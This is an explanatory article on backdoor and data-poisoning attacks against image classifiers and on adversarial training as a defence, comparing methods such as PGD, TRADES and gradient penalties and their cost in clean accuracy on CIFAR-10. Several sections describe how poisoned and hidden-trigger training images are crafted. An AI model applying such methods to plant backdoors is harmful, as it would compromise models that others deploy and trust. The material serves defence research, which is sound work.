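# Adversarial training as a defence against small trigger perturbations, and its cost in clean accuracy

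## Poisoned training data, triggers and the size of a perturbation

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training data. To attack an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, the attacker alters a small share of the training pictures. The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. For example, a road sign classifier might identify every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker, which it classifies as speed limit signs.

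Adversarial training, which researchers developed against an attack other than backdoors, trains a model to keep its prediction when every pixel of a picture changes slightly. It usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Many backdoor attacks also use small changes to pictures, so adversarial training may help against them too. How much it helps depends on whether the change is in the training pictures or in the picture that triggers the backdoor, and on how "small" is defined.

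### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest probability is its prediction. Training means finding good parameters, and for that one needs a loss function, L(x, y, θ), which measures how far the model's output for picture x lies from the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the model gives y almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Given n labelled pictures, training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

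θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The training program approaches this minimum in small steps. At each step it takes a handful of pictures, computes the gradient (the direction in which their loss rises fastest as the parameters change) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that pictures the model currently gets wrong tend to affect the parameters most. An attacker who can add only a few pictures therefore has reason to make them hard to classify.

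The usual test bed is CIFAR-10. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, one of its creators, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image.

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly; the network that Turner and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, which the attacker chooses. The attacker needs both to be high, since a victim who sees poor clean accuracy will not deploy the model. Research on adversarial training also reports robust accuracy,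 the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation that an evaluation attack finds within a stated bound.

Attack success rates from different papers are not always directly comparable. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, because on CIFAR-10 including them would give even a failed attack a success rate of about 10%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, worked on face recognition and counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85. Other researchers report how many triggered images the model still classifies correctly, so a low number means a successful attack.

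### How poison enters a model

Poisoning covers any attack on the training stage. Some attackers want to ruin the whole model, which ordinary accuracy checks tend to reveal, and others want a single chosen picture misclassified. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, regard the backdoor as the more ambitious goal, because the attacker wants any picture that carries the trigger to be misclassified and all others to be classified correctly.

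The simplest way to plant a backdoor is a dirty-label attack. The attacker takes pictures from various classes, pastes the trigger on them and changes their labels to the target class. When Turner and colleagues reproduced such an attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. But anyone who checks the data can see that a frog labelled "bird" is wrong. Turner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a poisoned training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included roughly 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled.

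A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, which makes it harder to carry out. If a picture of a bird carries a small pattern and the label "bird", the model can classify it from the bird alone and is unlikely to learn the pattern. Turner and colleagues tested this by adding the trigger only to pictures from the target class. Even with a quarter of that class poisoned (1,250 images), the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then altered each picture slightly before adding the trigger, so that its natural features were hard to use. With that change, 75 correctly labelled images gave more than 50% success on half the classes.

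The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the victim trains the model. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and fits all of them to the collected data. Fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has trained and adjusts it on a smaller dataset, often changing only the last layers. Fine-tuning is easier for some attacks to target, because an attacker who knows the pre-trained model knows in advance how most of the victim's network will respond to a picture. An attacker targeting a model trained from scratch has to guess, usually by using a surrogate model of their own in place of the victim's. The victim may also outsource the training entirely. A malicious trainer can then alter the training procedure as well as the data, and so has much more control than someone who only leaves doctored pictures on the web.

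### Three measures of size

Researchers usually measure a change to an image with one of three norms. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines all three. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change, and a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its colour values change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

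Most work on adversarial training uses the L-infinity norm and writes the bound as epsilon. A bound of 16/255 lets a pixel value of 120 become anything from 104 to 136, and all 3,072 values in the image can change by this much at once. Some papers write the same bound as 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, or as about 0.063 on a 0 to 1 scale.

An 8 by 8 patch covers 64 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 6%, but can change each of them completely. The table gives the maximum size of several kinds of change to such an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

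| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 16/255 | 1,024 | 3.48 | 0.063 |
| 8 by 8 patch, full range | 64 | 13.86 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 patch, full range | 9 | 5.20 | 1 |
| One pixel, full range | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 pattern, each value shifts by 16/255 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.063 |

Which perturbation is larger depends on the norm. Flipping one pixel from black to white is half as large as the faint shift of the whole image under L2, but about sixteen times as large under L-infinity. As Carlini and Wagner say, none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly. A trigger can therefore look tiny and still far exceed an L-infinity bound of 16/255.

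### The poison and the trigger need not match

Before training, a backdoor attacker adds a poison perturbation to some of the training images. The poison bound is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel in those images. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to a test image. The poison perturbation may or may not contain the trigger, and the two can differ greatly in size.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses the same visible patch to poison the training images and to trigger the attack later. The attacker adds the patch to some training images and changes their labels. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner made the model misclassify at least 99.9% of the marked digits as the attacker intended, and error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On road signs, a yellow square about the size of a sticky note made the model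 classify 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits, while average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The attack also worked on a real stop sign with a sticky note on it.

The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues spreads a faint pattern, such as a cartoon cat or random noise, over the whole picture. Each pixel value in the new image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original value, k is the pattern's value at that point and α is the blend ratio. With 115 poisoned pictures in a training set of some 600,000 faces, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Even a faint pattern can exceed a small perturbation bound, because blending can change a value by up to α times the full range. A ratio of 0.2 can shift a value by 51 levels out of 255, about three times what a bound of 16/255 permits. Staying inside that bound for every picture and pattern would require an α of about 0.06 or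 less.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth distortion of the image as its trigger, moving existing pixels instead of changing their colour or adding a pattern. The distortion is the same in training and at test time. On CIFAR-10, the model kept a clean accuracy of 94.15% with an attack success rate of 99.55%. People took 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine, against 8.7% of pictures with a patch. The attacker controls the training and gives the model both warped images with false labels and randomly warped images with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. The L-infinity norm describes such a trigger poorly, because moving a sharp edge between black and white by half a pixel changes some values by half the full range, though the picture looks the same.

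The Hidden Trigger Backdoor attack breaks the link between training and test. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, never show the victim the trigger during training. Suppose the attacker wants birds with a patch to pass for dogs. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, t, and a picture of a bird with the patch on it, s̃, and then searches for a third picture, z, that looks like the dog but produces nearly the same internal activity in the network as the patched bird. In symbols, with f for the activity in one of the network's later layers:

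minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The poison perturbation was bounded at 16/255. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the picture back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. The result is a picture of a dog with the correct label and no visible patch. When the victim fine-tunes on enough of these pictures, the boundary between the classes moves, and the model classifies patched birds as dogs. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with an 8 by 8 patch in the corner at test time, accuracy on patched images fell from 99.3% to 18.2%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 97.1%.

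In one experiment, on pairs of ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues varied the two sizes separately. Raising the poison bound from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered accuracy on patched images only from 46.0% to 42.2%. Enlarging the test-time patch from 15 to 60 pixels a side, on images 224 pixels wide, lowered it from 63.0% to 11.8%. They acknowledge that part of the second drop may come from the patch covering the object, but the size of the trigger still mattered far more in this attack than the size of the poison.

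The attack's reliance on fine-tuning is a serious limitation. It weakened when the victim retrained three layers instead of one, and *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes it as ineffective against models trained from scratch. The attack introduced in *Sleeper Agent* also combines bounded poison with a visible patch, but it works on models trained from scratch.

Some of the other attacks also use a weaker perturbation in the poisoned training data than in the test-time trigger. Chen and colleagues recommend a low blend ratio in training, where someone may inspect the pictures, and a higher one at test time, because success rises with the ratio. In one variant, they blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training faces at a ratio of 0.2, then attacked with the sunglasses at full strength and succeeded more than 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues trained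 with a pattern that shifted pixel values by only 16 levels. Wherever that faint pattern gave a success rate above 20%, the full black-and-white version raised the rate to essentially 100%.

"Small-magnitude" can thus describe the poison perturbation, the trigger or both, and a defence may cover one and miss the other. Suppose a defender uses adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, so that the model learns to hold its prediction under any change of up to 8 levels per value. A blended trigger with a ratio of 0.03 falls inside that radius, so the defence addresses the trigger itself. An 8 by 8 patch that changes values by 100 levels or more falls far outside it. Adversarial training could help against the patch only at an earlier stage, by keeping the poisoned images from shifting the model during training. The defender's training radius and the attacker's poison bound are separate quantities,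 although papers write both as epsilon.

Defences that examine the training data can have the opposite weakness. A person looking through a BadNets training set can find the patch, but a Hidden Trigger set doesn't contain one. Saha and colleagues also tried a statistical filter that looks for poisoned images by the activity they produce inside the model, and in eight of ten class pairs it removed none of the 100 poisoned images. The shape of the trigger matters too. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one form of adversarial training stopped patches but missed blended patterns. According to NIST, most backdoor defences still assumed a fixed trigger pattern as of 2025. The agency also wants defences against test-time attacks to be tested against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the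 defence. An attacker using a backdoor could adapt the poison, the trigger or both.

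## What adversarial training adds to the loss

Ordinary training measures the loss only on the images in the training set. A network can bring that loss close to zero and still change its answer when someone alters an image slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network that classified 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. An attacker can make them without access to the training data, using only knowledge of the trained model or a similar one.

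Adversarial training makes adversarial examples throughout training and computes the loss on them.

### From the average loss to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues keep the average loss of ordinary training but add an imaginary adversary, who may change each picture before the program computes its loss. The adversary can add any perturbation δ whose L-infinity norm is at most ε, and picks the one that raises the loss the most. Training then looks for the parameters that do best against those choices:

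θ* = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ, θ) ]

In this min-max objective, the inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures that attack produces. Each picture has its own δᵢ, with one entry for each of its 3,072 values. The adversary can reach any picture in a box around xᵢ with sides of length 2ε.

A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change a correct prediction, which a low average loss doesn't. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If its maximum over the box is below 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere in the box, so the model always predicts it. The guarantee covers only the pictures for which the defender knows the true maximum, and it doesn't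 automatically extend to new ones.

The objective also uses the training set as it is. If an attacker has pasted a patch on a picture of a frog and labelled it "bird", that pair enters the sum like any other, and training will push the model to predict "bird" for every picture within ε of the patched frog. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same formula and then adapts it to poisoning.

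### One training step

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so the training program searches for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Saha and colleagues used to make hidden-trigger poison. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 levels and took seven search steps of 2 levels each. For each handful of pictures, the program does the following:

1. It picks a random start point in the box by adding a random number between −8 and 8 to each pixel value.
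2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, with the parameters held fixed. It then moves each value 2 levels up where the gradient is positive and 2 levels down where it is negative.
3. It projects the picture back into the box: any value now more than 8 levels from the original goes back to exactly 8 levels away. The program runs steps 2 and 3 seven times.
4. It computes the loss on the final perturbed picture, with the original label, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss.

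In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one search step is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y, θ)) )

A pixel with an original value of 120 might have a random start at 123. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. The search uses only the gradient's sign because the L-infinity norm lets every value move by the full amount at once. Changing a value that has little effect on the loss therefore doesn't limit how far the others can move.

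Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although a different θ would have led the search to a different perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, at a true maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that fixed perturbed picture. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, since the network's loss has kinks and PGD may stop at a local maximum. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

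Mądry and colleagues also tested the search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much worse perturbations. The result is evidence about typical images, but it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation within the allowed range. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, stresses that gradient search isn't guaranteed to find even a nearly worst perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

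### The extra loss, in a case with two inputs

The min-max objective has no visible extra term, but one subtraction brings it out:

worst-case loss = L(x, y, θ) + [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) − L(x, y, θ) ]

The bracketed term is the extra loss that the adversary can cause. It is never negative, because the adversary can choose δ = 0. Adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus this extra loss, with a fixed weight of 1. The defender can change the size of the extra loss only by changing ε.

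Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the term can be computed exactly for a linear classifier. A classifier with two inputs and the weights 2 and −1 gives a picture with the values 0.4 and 0.3 a score of 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. A positive score means class A, which is the correct answer, so the margin (the score counted in favour of the correct class) is also 0.5. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), or 0.474.

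Now suppose an adversary can change each input by up to 0.1. The loss rises most when the first input, which has a positive weight, drops to 0.3 and the second, which has a negative weight, rises to 0.4. The score becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The loss rises to 0.598, so the added term is 0.124.

Training can shrink this term by making the weights smaller or the margin larger. With the same weights and a margin of 5, the adversary still reduces the margin by 0.3, but the loss rises by only about 0.002. Goodfellow and colleagues contrast this with L1 weight decay, an older method that adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. That penalty stays as large even when the model is confident and right.

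The effect of a small shift grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, a shift of 8/255 per value lowers the margin by 0.96. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on average because the changes cancel out, so training on noisy pictures is a poor substitute for adversarial training. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale and got an error rate of 89.4%. Training with random noise of that size left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%.

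### Explicit terms and their weights

Several methods give the adversarial part of the loss a weight of its own. The oldest of those compared here is the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues:

α · L(x, y, θ) + (1 − α) · L(x + δ, y, θ)

Goodfellow et al. found δ with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which they named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Rearranged, the mixed loss is the ordinary loss plus (1 − α) times the extra loss from the adversary. They used α = 0.5 throughout and didn't try other values. At α = 0 the formula becomes the min-max objective, except that FGSM is a cruder way to search for the worst-case δ.

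Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error instead of the loss. Robust error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong somewhere in the box. Some of them it gets wrong even without a perturbation, which is the natural error. The others it classifies correctly, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed perturbation carries them across. Their share is the boundary error, and so:

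robust error = natural error + boundary error

Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for x, and D measures how far two such lists differ. With several classes, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. *THAT* (2021) points out that with very many classes, the sum in this divergence comes mostly from classes that have almost no probability. This weakness is mild for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

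The search in TRADES starts from a slightly noisy copy of the picture, since the divergence has zero gradient at the picture itself. The second term doesn't contain the label, so it penalises a change of prediction even where the prediction is wrong, and it can be computed on unlabelled pictures. A false label in a poisoned training set would affect the loss only through the first term, whereas in the min-max objective it also influences the search for δ.

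The weight 1/λ sets how much boundary error counts relative to natural error. Zhang and colleagues varied it with ε fixed at 0.031, about 8/255. As 1/λ rose from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Most of the gain in robustness came by the time 1/λ reached 1. Going from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. With a larger network, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% and reduced boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%.

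The third form needs no search at all. For a small δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

Inside an L-infinity box, the δ that maximises the last product is ε times the sign of the gradient. The product then equals ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. So to first order, adversarial training adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, weighted by ε. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this result for other norms as well; for an L2 bound, the penalty uses the L2 norm of the gradient. They also show that the half-and-half mixed loss corresponds to a weight of ε/2.

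In the linear example, the gradient values are −0.755 and 0.378. At ε = 0.1, they give an approximate penalty of 0.113, close to the exact 0.124. At ε = 0.5, the approximate penalty is 0.566 and the exact penalty is 0.839. The table applies all four objectives to the example with ε = 0.1.

| Objective | Quantity added to the ordinary loss | Weight | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Extra loss from the worst perturbation | 1 (fixed) | 0.124 |
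| Mixed loss | Extra loss from the worst perturbation | 1 − α = 0.5 | 0.062 |
| TRADES | Divergence between the two predictions | 1/λ = 6 | 0.065 |
| Gradient penalty | Sum of the absolute gradient values | ε = 0.1 | 0.113 |

The divergence is only 0.011 here. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so a weight of 6 in TRADES is less drastic than it looks.

How well the first-order picture holds for real networks depends on ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, with the mixed loss and with seven-step PGD, and all of these methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But they attacked the networks with changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. At ε = 0.031, Zhang and colleagues report 47.0% robust accuracy for the min-max objective, 45.9% for a mixed loss, 56.6% for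 TRADES with a weight of 6, and 0% for a gradient penalty. The gradient penalty can hardly have constrained its network, which kept a clean accuracy of 95.3%, the same as a network with ordinary training, so the 0% may partly reflect a weak setting.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) penalises the squared L2 norm of the gradient, with a weight of κ/2, and proves for a simplified model that this penalty weakens some backdoors. The squared norm measures the model's total sensitivity in all directions, whereas the unsquared L2 norm measures the effect of the single worst direction. Unlike ε, κ is not a distance, so it doesn't measure how far a pixel can move before the prediction changes.

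That difference applies to the other weights too. The training radius ε sets which pictures the adversary may use, and the weight sets how much a failure on those pictures counts relative to a failure on clean ones. When ε is very small, only the product of the two matters, so doubling one while halving the other leaves the objective nearly unchanged. This no longer holds at 8/255, because a penalty computed inside a box of 1/255, however heavy, never covers a picture 8 levels away. Two models trained with the same ε but different weights can also behave very differently, as the two ends of the TRADES experiment show, so the training radius alone doesn't describe the defence.

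The weight is also hard to choose in advance. Robey notes that a good value depends on the task and often takes expert knowledge to find. He proposes setting a limit on the clean loss and minimising the worst-case loss under that constraint. Training then adjusts the weight automatically, raising the weight on the clean loss while that loss is above the limit. The defender still has to choose the limit, but can measure the clean loss on clean data.

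### What the search costs

Each search step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about the same work as an ordinary training step, so seven search steps and one update take about eight times the work of ordinary training. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than ten times. Measured times vary with the number of search steps and the implementation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training of a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 took 15.4 minutes and adversarial training took 36.8. That is 2.4 times as long, which would fit a search of only one or two steps.

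Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation the search requires. FreeAT uses the same backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to the search, and removes the search. Its method penalises the model's response to changes of size ε along a fixed set of directions, chosen because they affect the model most.

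Memory also limits adversarial training of large models. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of an image model's parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting those parameters to zero in a finished model cut its robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. Their method updates only the important parameters, which saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, because it still runs the full search and computes the full gradient.

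### When one search step fails

The most obvious way to reduce the computation is to search with a single step, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. At small ε this can work, because the loss is nearly linear across the box and one step lands close to where PGD would. At larger ε it can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples at ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of one-step adversarial examples and 0.0% of PGD examples.

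This failure, catastrophic overfitting, often sets in suddenly. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, using one step from a random starting point. Its robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD peaked at 26.0%, when its clean accuracy was 54.7%. Robust accuracy collapsed in the thirteenth pass through the data. By the end of training, the network had 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% accuracy on one-step examples and 0% against PGD. All three runs collapsed in the same way. A defender who measured only clean accuracy, or only accuracy against the kind of attack used in training, would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

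Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse as a kind of backdoor that the training procedure creates without an attacker. The program computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Using a single step restricts the possible perturbations so much that the network can learn to recognise them and classify the picture by the perturbation, which works like a trigger for the correct class. The network then does very well on one-step examples but has no resistance to any other attack.

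Their best evidence comes from interventions. They estimated the part of the perturbation that pictures of the same class share, and added a penalty that discourages the network from producing it. With this penalty, the collapse didn't occur, and the final network had 73.3% clean accuracy and 34.0% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD. Fine-tuning on clean pictures, a common repair for backdoored models, restored robustness after a collapse, though the problem tended to return as adversarial training continued. They also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights. A penalty on those weights kept training stable in all three runs, with a final robust accuracy of 36.2%.

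One-step perturbations were less alike within a class than PGD perturbations. This fits the explanation less well, because a strong trigger for each class should make them look alike. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, which pictures of the same class share. They also found that the network's predictions on one-step examples were much more uniform within a class, and they describe the trigger as weak.

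They also tried their weight penalty on poisoned data in which every training picture of a class carried the same faint pattern. Ordinary training on this data left the network close to guessing on clean images. At a poison bound of 6/255, the weight penalty restored clean accuracy to 86.5%, about the same as adversarial training, in less than half the time. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%, against 86.3% with adversarial training. The penalty was less effective there because the network no longer needed unusually large weights to learn the stronger pattern.

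## How clean accuracy falls as epsilon grows on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, a mid-sized network with ordinary training classifies between 90% and 95% of the test images correctly. Adversarial training lowers that to about 88% at a training radius of 4/255, about 80% at 8/255, and between 59% and 70% at 16/255. Much larger networks that also train on millions of generated images lose far less accuracy, and the best exceed 95% clean accuracy at 8/255.

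### Clean accuracy by training radius

Four studies of poisoned data, published from 2020 to 2022, report clean accuracy with and without adversarial training. Souri and colleagues, Geiping and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Weng, Lee and Wu used a smaller network in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. *Make Some Noise* (2022), a paper about adversarial training that needs less computation, reports a longer series of results on unpoisoned data for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, and WideResNet-28-10, which is deeper and much wider.

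Each row of the table comes from a single study. The figures are percentages, and a dash means the study gives no figure for that radius.

| Study | Network | No defence | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 92.31 | 88.63 | – | – | – |
| Geiping and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 91.97 | – | 77.80 | – | 58.98 |
| Weng and colleagues | Small network | 90 | – | 76.5 | – | 62.8 |
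| Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.50 | 87.17 | – | about 80 | about 70 |
| *Make Some Noise* | PreActResNet-18 | – | 88.34 | 80.71 | 71.24 | 62.11 |
| *Make Some Noise* | WideResNet-28-10 | – | 89.65 | 82.82 | 74.0 | 64.17 |

In the row for Gao and colleagues, the first two figures come from models trained on blended poison, and the two rounded figures come from a separate experiment with patch poison. The choice of poison probably has little effect on these figures, since poisoning lowered clean accuracy only from 92.31% to 92.16% in the main experiment of Souri and colleagues.

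At an epsilon of 4/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points in Souri and colleagues' experiment and by 7.3 points in Gao and colleagues'. Most of this difference comes from the undefended models, since the two defended models are only 1.5 points apart. A weak undefended baseline therefore makes the drop in accuracy look smaller.

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports an unusually small drop in clean accuracy. Its ResNet-18 scored 85.58% with ordinary training, 88.79% with adversarial training at 2/255 and 83.50% at 12/255. The ordinary model's score may be low because it trained for only 50 passes through the data, while the adversarially trained models had 200. That difference doesn't explain why accuracy fell by only 5 points between 2/255 and 12/255, when it fell by 20 in *Make Some Noise*.

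### Network, search steps and schedule

Defended models in the table differ by several points at the same radius, partly because their networks differ in size. Weng and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the small pattern detectors in each layer) and trained at 8/255 with five search steps. Clean accuracy rose from 79.3% to 83.7%, while an ordinary model's rose only from 90% to 91.5%, so the defence lowered accuracy by 7.8 points in the larger network and 10.7 in the smaller one. In *Make Some Noise*, using the wider network raised clean accuracy by about 2 points at both 8/255 and 16/255.

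Using more search steps also tends to lower clean accuracy, because a longer search gives the network harder images to learn from. When Weng and colleagues used ten steps instead of five, their smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.5%. The effect was weaker in *Make Some Noise*, where two steps gave 81.41% at 8/255 and ten steps gave 80.71%. At 16/255, two steps gave an average clean accuracy of 64.81%, higher than with ten steps, but robust accuracy was only 9.6% and varied widely between runs, a sign of catastrophic overfitting.

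The training schedule can also shift clean accuracy by a few points. *Make Some Noise* compared a short and a long schedule for a one-step method at 8/255. The short schedule gave 80.58% clean and 48.12% robust accuracy, while the long one ended with 83.18% clean and 36.56% robust accuracy. This drop in robust accuracy is called robust overfitting. The network keeps getting better at resisting perturbations of its training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. Saving the model at its most robust point during the long schedule gave 80.8% clean and 48.48% robust accuracy, close to the short schedule's results.

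A study that trains for a long time and reports the final model can therefore show higher clean accuracy but lower robustness than one that stops early. Gao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, while most of the models in *Make Some Noise* were trained for 30. That may account for part of the 8-point difference between their ResNet-type networks at 12/255 and 16/255. The figures from Geiping and colleagues come from a different set-up, in which the victim retrains only the last layer on poisoned data. They note that this gives defences based on robust training less control over the model.

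### What a larger radius buys

In the full PreActResNet-18 series from *Make Some Noise*, clean accuracy falls further as epsilon grows. Each figure is an average of three runs with ten search steps.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at the same radius (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.25 | 79.47 |
| 4/255 | 88.34 | 68.29 |
| 6/255 | 84.79 | 58.85 |
| 8/255 | 80.71 | 51.33 |
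| 10/255 | 76.13 | 45.02 |
| 12/255 | 71.24 | 39.93 |
| 14/255 | 66.7 | 36.02 |
| 16/255 | 62.11 | 32.22 |

Raising epsilon from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The drop is 4.1 points from 6/255 to 8/255, and between 4.5 and 4.9 points for each further increase of 2/255. *Make Some Noise* describes performance at 16/255 as too degraded for most applications. It also reports clean accuracy of 51.63% at 20/255 and 40.16% at 24/255 with a one-step method.

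Many poisoning attacks, including those that Souri et al. and Geiping et al. tested, use a poison bound of 16/255. A defender who trained at the same radius would lose roughly 25 to 33 points of clean accuracy on a mid-sized network. When Geiping et al. doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by a further 18.8 points, while attack success stayed at 5%. Training took about 42 minutes at both radii, compared with 8 minutes for ordinary training.

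To test whether a larger training radius makes a model more robust, one has to keep the size of the attack fixed, but in the last column of the table the attack grows with the training radius. *Make Some Noise* compared eight low-compute training methods, attacking every model at 8/255. With the paper's own method, N-FGSM, which adds random noise before a single search step, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 increased robust accuracy from 48.12% to 50.23% and reduced clean accuracy from 80.58% to 71.46%. Raising it further to 16/255 lowered both, to 46.46% robust and 63.18% clean. GradAlign, which uses a penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, gave nearly the same results.

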